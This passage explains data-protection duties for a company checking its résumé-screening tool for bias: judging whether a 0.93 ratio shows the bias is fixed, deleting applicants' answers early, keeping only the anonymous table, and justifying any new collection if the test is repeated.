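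The company must decide for itself whether a ratio of 0.93 means it has corrected the bias. If it decides that it has, it must delete the answers at once, even if only two of the six months have passed. It can keep the table, which identifies nobody, and its written reasons. If it retrains the tool on new résumés a year later and wants to repeat the test, it must once again show that other data would not be enough and ask applicants for their answers.
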